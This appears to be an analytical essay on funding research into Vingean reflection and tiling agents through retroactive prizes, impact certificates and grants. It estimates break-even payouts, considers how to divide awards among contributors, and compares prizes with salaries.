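The closest thing to an impact certificate for Vingean reflection is a joke, a model certificate in the early proposal that warned about harmful projects. In it, Hypatia, a mathematician in ancient Alexandria, undertakes to publish a paper proving that Vingean reflection is possible, ghost-written for Ada Lovelace, who won't be born for another 1,400 years. Hypatia offers half of the impact for sale. The proposal describes this as a good certificate. It is clear what Hypatia will do, who will own the result, and that it will take many centuries to find out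 how much the paper was worth.

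## Would retroactive funding suit this problem?

The argument for paying afterwards has three steps:

1. Nobody can state in advance what a good theory of Vingean reflection must achieve.
2. People who look back on the work will know more about its value than anyone does now.
3. A funder should therefore promise money today and let later judges decide who gets it.

The first step is the strongest, because a prize for almost any exact statement about tiling would have gone to a design that the researchers soon found inadequate. But leaving the criteria open raises a serious worry in a field this small. Hanson (1993), in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*, points out that a prize must either name specific accomplishments of foreseeable value or give its judges a lot of freedom, which can hide bias.

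The second step holds only if waiting lets evaluators learn more about the work's value. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding*, which describes a kind of digital impact certificate, makes this a condition. If a later evaluation would reach the same result as an earlier one, the funder might as well make a grant upfront.

Recognition in science often comes late. *Interdisciplinarity* (2018) puts the average delay between a Nobel-winning paper and its prize at around 20 years, and *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that the delay was growing in every field. Part of the delay may come from a queue of deserving candidates, so it doesn't prove that later judges are wiser. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) gives better evidence. It studies papers that attract intense attention only after years of neglect, a pattern that citation models can't predict. The most extreme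 cases became important in disciplines other than their own, where a grant committee would probably not have looked.

### What hindsight has settled so far

The first tiling results are now 13 years old, so they offer a small test of how well this work can be judged in hindsight. Researchers settled the mathematical questions quickly, finding the main faults in Marcello's waterfall within about two years. But it is still unclear whether any of this work helps people decide when to trust a real AI system. MIRI has given up the programme, while Demski has continued it.

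Even a judge who knew how everything turned out would have to estimate what would have happened without the theorem. Suppose that in 2035 a developer cites a tiling result as the reason for cancelling a risky handover to a new AI system, and nothing goes wrong. The handover might have been harmless anyway. Or an AI model might have proved the same theorem in an afternoon, in which case the original proof was valuable only because it came earlier.

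In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, Hanson proposes testing how reliable such judgements are by paying separate teams of historians to rank intellectual works from several centuries ago, then checking whether the teams agree. A funder could do this cheaply for tiling by asking two panels to rank the results of 2012 to 2016. If the panels disagreed about work this old, the funder would be rash to promise millions of dollars based on a panel's verdict in 2036.

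### How large must the promise be?

Take the $144,000 that Demski asked for as the cost of a year's work. Assume that the researcher has a one-in-ten chance of a payout, has to wait ten years for it, and could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money. To break even on average, the researcher needs a payout of

$144,000 ÷ 0.1 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $2.35 million.

The low odds of success multiply the cost by 10, and the wait multiplies it by another 1.63. The table shows that the result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Its last row uses the 30% return that Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders* takes as a high benchmark for what an investor could earn elsewhere.

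| Chance of a payout | Wait | Return elsewhere | Payout needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 5% | $2.35 million |
| 1 in 10 | 20 years | 5% | $3.82 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 years | 5% | $23.5 million |
| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 30% | $19.9 million |

None of these figures is adjusted for risk. The researcher gets nothing nine times out of ten. Few people can work for a year on those terms, so somebody has to advance the money.

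An investor can spread the risk across projects, but needs many of them. If ten independent projects each have a one-in-ten chance of paying off, there is still a 35% chance that none does. With 30 projects that chance falls to about 4%, but there aren't 30 projects on tiling to invest in.

The investor also needs to know something the funder doesn't. If the funder thinks the project has a one-in-ten chance, a success is worth $144,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1.44 million under Alexander's pricing rule. To expect a return of at least 5% a year over ten years, the investor must put the chance of success at 16.3% or more. An investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere would need a chance of 138%, which is impossible, so they wouldn't take part unless the work cost them much less.

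Delaney expects delay to help the funder, whose money can grow in the meantime. A reader of Delaney's post replied that delay helps only if the funder expects a higher return than the researcher does. If everyone's money doubles every year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more than £1 million now. In the example above, $2.35 million in ten years is worth $1.44 million today at 5%, so a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it costs the funder $144,000, the same as the grant.

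### Paying a salary first and an award later

A grant can cover most of the cost and leave the rest to a later award. Demski thought he could manage on $100,000. If a grant supplied that, only $44,000 would depend on the judges, and the break-even payout would fall to about $717,000. If the grant covered everything, nobody would need the award for living expenses, so it could be any size and would serve as a reason to choose a good problem.

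The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already combines early money with later judgement in its speculation grants. According to SFF, about 40 "speculators" had budgets totalling roughly $20 million in early 2025 and could recommend grants from them in as little as a week. In its next main round, the fund evaluates each grant and adjusts the speculator's budget.

In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an institute. The evaluators later value that grant at $33,000 on their own scale. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, has chosen to return three times the assessed value of every grant to the recommender's budget, so Alice's budget gains $99,000 and ends at $249,000. None of this money goes to Alice personally, and the institute keeps its $50,000 regardless of the evaluation.

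Under this arrangement, the grantmaker bears the financial risk of a bad verdict, which does it much less harm than it would do a researcher. Demski received his $10,000 from this programme and kept it after the later rejection. The speculators who have made their names public include Yudkowsky, Soares, Jessica Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, all of whom know the mathematics.

The evaluation comes too soon to provide much hindsight for this purpose. A fund could add a second adjustment after ten years, though SFF describes even its present rules as non-binding.

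### Who gets the money?

The 2013 tiling paper names about a dozen contributors. Dividing $2.35 million equally among twelve people would give each about $196,000, regardless of how long they had worked on it.

Author lists don't reliably show who contributed to a result either. Demski is not an author of *Logical Induction*, but he points out that Garrabrant's history of the result mentions him repeatedly. Four students from a training programme helped Demski improve one of his own later papers.

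Contributors could agree on shares in advance, but they would have to do so before they knew whose idea would matter. Impact Markets' post ends by giving a co-founder 1% of the post's impact for reviewing the draft, which would come to $23,500 on a payout of $2.35 million. Certificates can keep track of such agreements. Gitcoin's *Retroactive funding ecosystem* describes hypercerts, which record the work, its dates and its contributors, and can be split or merged by their holders. Hypercerts explains that later funders can also use them to repay whoever advanced the money.

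Alternatively, the judges could pay people according to what each of them added. Suppose the consistency waterfall is worth $100,000, while Herreshoff's original design and Fallenstein and Christiano's change to it are worth nothing separately. Removing either part would lose the whole $100,000, so paying each side for what it added would take $200,000. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, averages what each contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could have arrived. Under this rule, each side would get $50,000. With twelve contributors, though, the judges would have to value more than 4,000 combinations of people.

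A cruder rule would have every winner pass 30% back to the work it most depended on. The winner of a $1 million award would keep $700,000 and pass on $300,000, of which the earlier work would keep $210,000 and pass on $90,000. Sometimes the dependence is obvious, as when *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds directly on *Understanding Trust*. In other cases the judges would have to decide how far back to go. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that researchers first studied tiling in formal logic because probability theory had no good tools for self-reference, and that Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later supplied them. Any probabilistic tiling theorem might depend partly on the work of all three.

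### Paying for failures and unfinished ideas

Passing money back would also reward designs that failed in useful ways. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody listed five key properties the tiling design lacked, that alone would make publishing it worth the effort. He compared the design with AIXI, whose exact definition had helped people say precisely what they disliked about it. By this standard, the designer of the waterfall and whoever found the button problem both deserved to be paid.

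A critic replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of AI, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. Later judges could answer part of this objection by checking whether anyone had used the lesson of a failure. Fallenstein and Christiano used the lesson of the waterfall, but that shows only that the failure helped the theory. A funder who doubted the whole theory would still have no reason to pay.

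Paying for every failure would attract designs made to fail, so it seems safer to pay for a failure only when later work builds on it. The funder could also make a small payment as soon as somebody posts an unfinished idea, and use the post's date to settle who had it first. The funder should keep part of the award for whoever completes the proof. Otherwise an early claim might discourage others from finishing it, as Bessis thinks his own did.

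### Ten juries for every year

A commenter on Delaney's post proposed a "Rolling Hindsight" prize that avoids choosing a single date for judging. It would cover ten years of work, beginning in 2027. Ten successive juries would consider each year's work, the first after one year and the last after ten. Each jury would give $10 million to whoever had done the most to make things go well in that year, or split it between several projects. The 100 awards would cost $1 billion over 20 years.

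If the first jury overlooked a theorem, nine others could still reward it. Researchers would also get some money sooner. Suppose a year's work again has a one-in-ten chance of success, and all ten juries recognise a success and pay the same amount. The researcher then breaks even with ten annual payments of about $186,000, or $1.86 million in total, instead of a single payment of $2.35 million at the end. This advantage disappears if only the last jury recognises the success.

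A tiling theorem would do badly in a contest against everything else that made the year go well. A single $10 million award would also pay for 69 years of work at Demski's rate. A fund for theory alone could keep the schedule and offer 100 awards of $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million.

The proposal's author thinks its success depends entirely on choosing the juries and getting them to describe what they value. Choosing experts may not be enough, because they can disagree about which work is promising. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* recalls that Christiano and Yudkowsky, both very knowledgeable about alignment, could never agree on whether a training scheme called IDA was a promising route to safe AI. Somebody had suggested a grand prize that required both of them to approve the solution. The post says this would be better than nothing, but that a thousand researchers probably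 wouldn't see it as fair.

In the comments on Delaney's post, Manifund's Austin Chen suggested a panel that would choose the best AI safety work of each year, like a Nobel committee. He thought prestige would be the main reward and that people overrate a large pot of money. Another commenter replied that money can help a new prize become prestigious. Prestige would help a researcher without an income mostly by making the next grant easier to get.

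Hanson proposes having historians in the distant future judge today's work. At a 7% return, one dollar grows to a million in 204 years, so a small fund could eventually buy much of the historians' time. They would evaluate perhaps 1% of works, chosen at random. Meanwhile, traders would bet on how each work would rank if the historians chose it, and today's funders could use the prices as an estimate of that ranking. But such a market needs traders who understand the papers, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even reviewers.

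AI could do some of the judging, such as tracing which later proofs use an earlier lemma and whether they still work without it. A model trained only on texts from before 2013 could show how easily somebody else would have found the consistency waterfall. But a funder who let an AI system decide which theory of trust deserves the money would already be trusting it on the question the theory is supposed to answer.

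### Will the payer still be there?

Impact Markets expects that a typical paper's success will be fairly clear after two or three years, but that most of its value will become clear only after about ten. Its example investor, who expects a tenfold return and could earn 30% a year elsewhere, loses interest if the wait exceeds eight or nine years. Impact Markets proposes a chain of retro funders, which could make the wait short enough for such an investor. The last funder in the chain might be a start-up that promises to pay part of what it earns if it goes public.

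The later funder has to pay enough to cover the first funder's losses on failed projects. In Impact Markets' illustration, one project in five fails between the two purchases, and the later funder pays 120% of the earlier price, which is too little. If the first funder buys five certificates at $100,000 each, it spends $500,000 and sells the other four for $480,000 after one fails. It needs 125% to break even, and more to cover interest.

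Each new link is also another payer that might disappear. If a payer has a 3% chance of failing each year, it has only a 74% chance of lasting ten years, which raises the break-even payout from $2.35 million to $3.18 million. Impact Markets had a grant through FTX's Future Fund, which shut down when the exchange collapsed. Delaney therefore advises putting prize money in a vehicle with very little risk of bankruptcy. That protects the researcher, but the funder can't use the money for anything else in the meantime.

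A funder that has the money may still change its mind. Once the theorem exists, paying can't help produce it, so refusing would save money, even though it was worth being the kind of funder that pays. Somebody who has lost the coin toss in counterfactual mugging is in the same position. Human funders can bind themselves with a contract or rely on their wish to keep a good reputation.

Manifund has suggested that the final buyer of impact will probably be God, or an aligned superintelligence. The superintelligence might be an excellent judge, and it would exist only if alignment had gone well. But nobody can sign a contract on its behalf, and researchers can't use a possible future payment to cover their rent now. To count on the money, they would need good reason to believe that a more capable mind would choose to pay, which is close to the problem of Vingean reflection itself.

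The money may also come too late to matter. Demski acknowledges that many people expect superintelligence within a few years and that tiling research may be too slow. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that money will be useless to them by 2036 needs twice the payout, about $4.7 million. If developers hand most of their research over to AI within three years, a prize that people take ten years to trust won't produce the theorems in time.

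### Why not just pay a salary?

In a quick 2022 investigation, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered a very large alignment prize and warned that it might be worse than offering researchers very large salaries. A salary buys close to full-time work without the need to run a contest, while a prize may buy ten hours of someone's spare time. Rethink Priorities also advised against an enormous prize for theory or philosophy, and preferred prizes for engineering problems where everyone can see whether a solution works.

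Its estimates, though rough, support the case for salaries. A moderately successful $1 billion prize might attract 175,000 hours of research at about $5,700 an hour, nearly 100 times Demski's rate of $60. The prize came close to his rate, at $57 an hour, only if it was far more successful than expected and $100 million attracted as much work as $1 billion. The author had spent about 16 hours on the investigation and had doubts about basing these figures on the Millennium Prizes in mathematics.

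Ordinary grant programmes can also be large. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that its Alignment Project has £27 million available and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. Grantmakers can understand the theory too. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* is by a grantmaker who has their own research agenda in corrigibility, a neighbouring field, and watches for applicants with only a superficial understanding of it. The grantmaker admits that publishing these views makes them easier to exploit, and suspects that some applicants cite the agenda because an AI agent told them to.

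The reply is that a salary goes only to people a committee already recognises. UK AISI's criteria include "actionability", and tiling would probably score badly on that because Demski himself thinks practical advice is a long way off. Demski was the obvious candidate in his field, but he still needed a private donor to fund him.

But a promise of money in 2034 would not have paid his bills in 2024. At the break-even point, the promise and the grant cost the funder the same on average, and compensating the researcher for the risk makes the promise more expensive. So a salary is the better choice for somebody the funder already wants to support. A later award makes more sense for people the funder would never have thought of, particularly those who already have an income. A mathematician like Weaver, who came to the problem from outside, might spend a few months on it without a new salary,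 for a reasonable chance of being paid afterwards.
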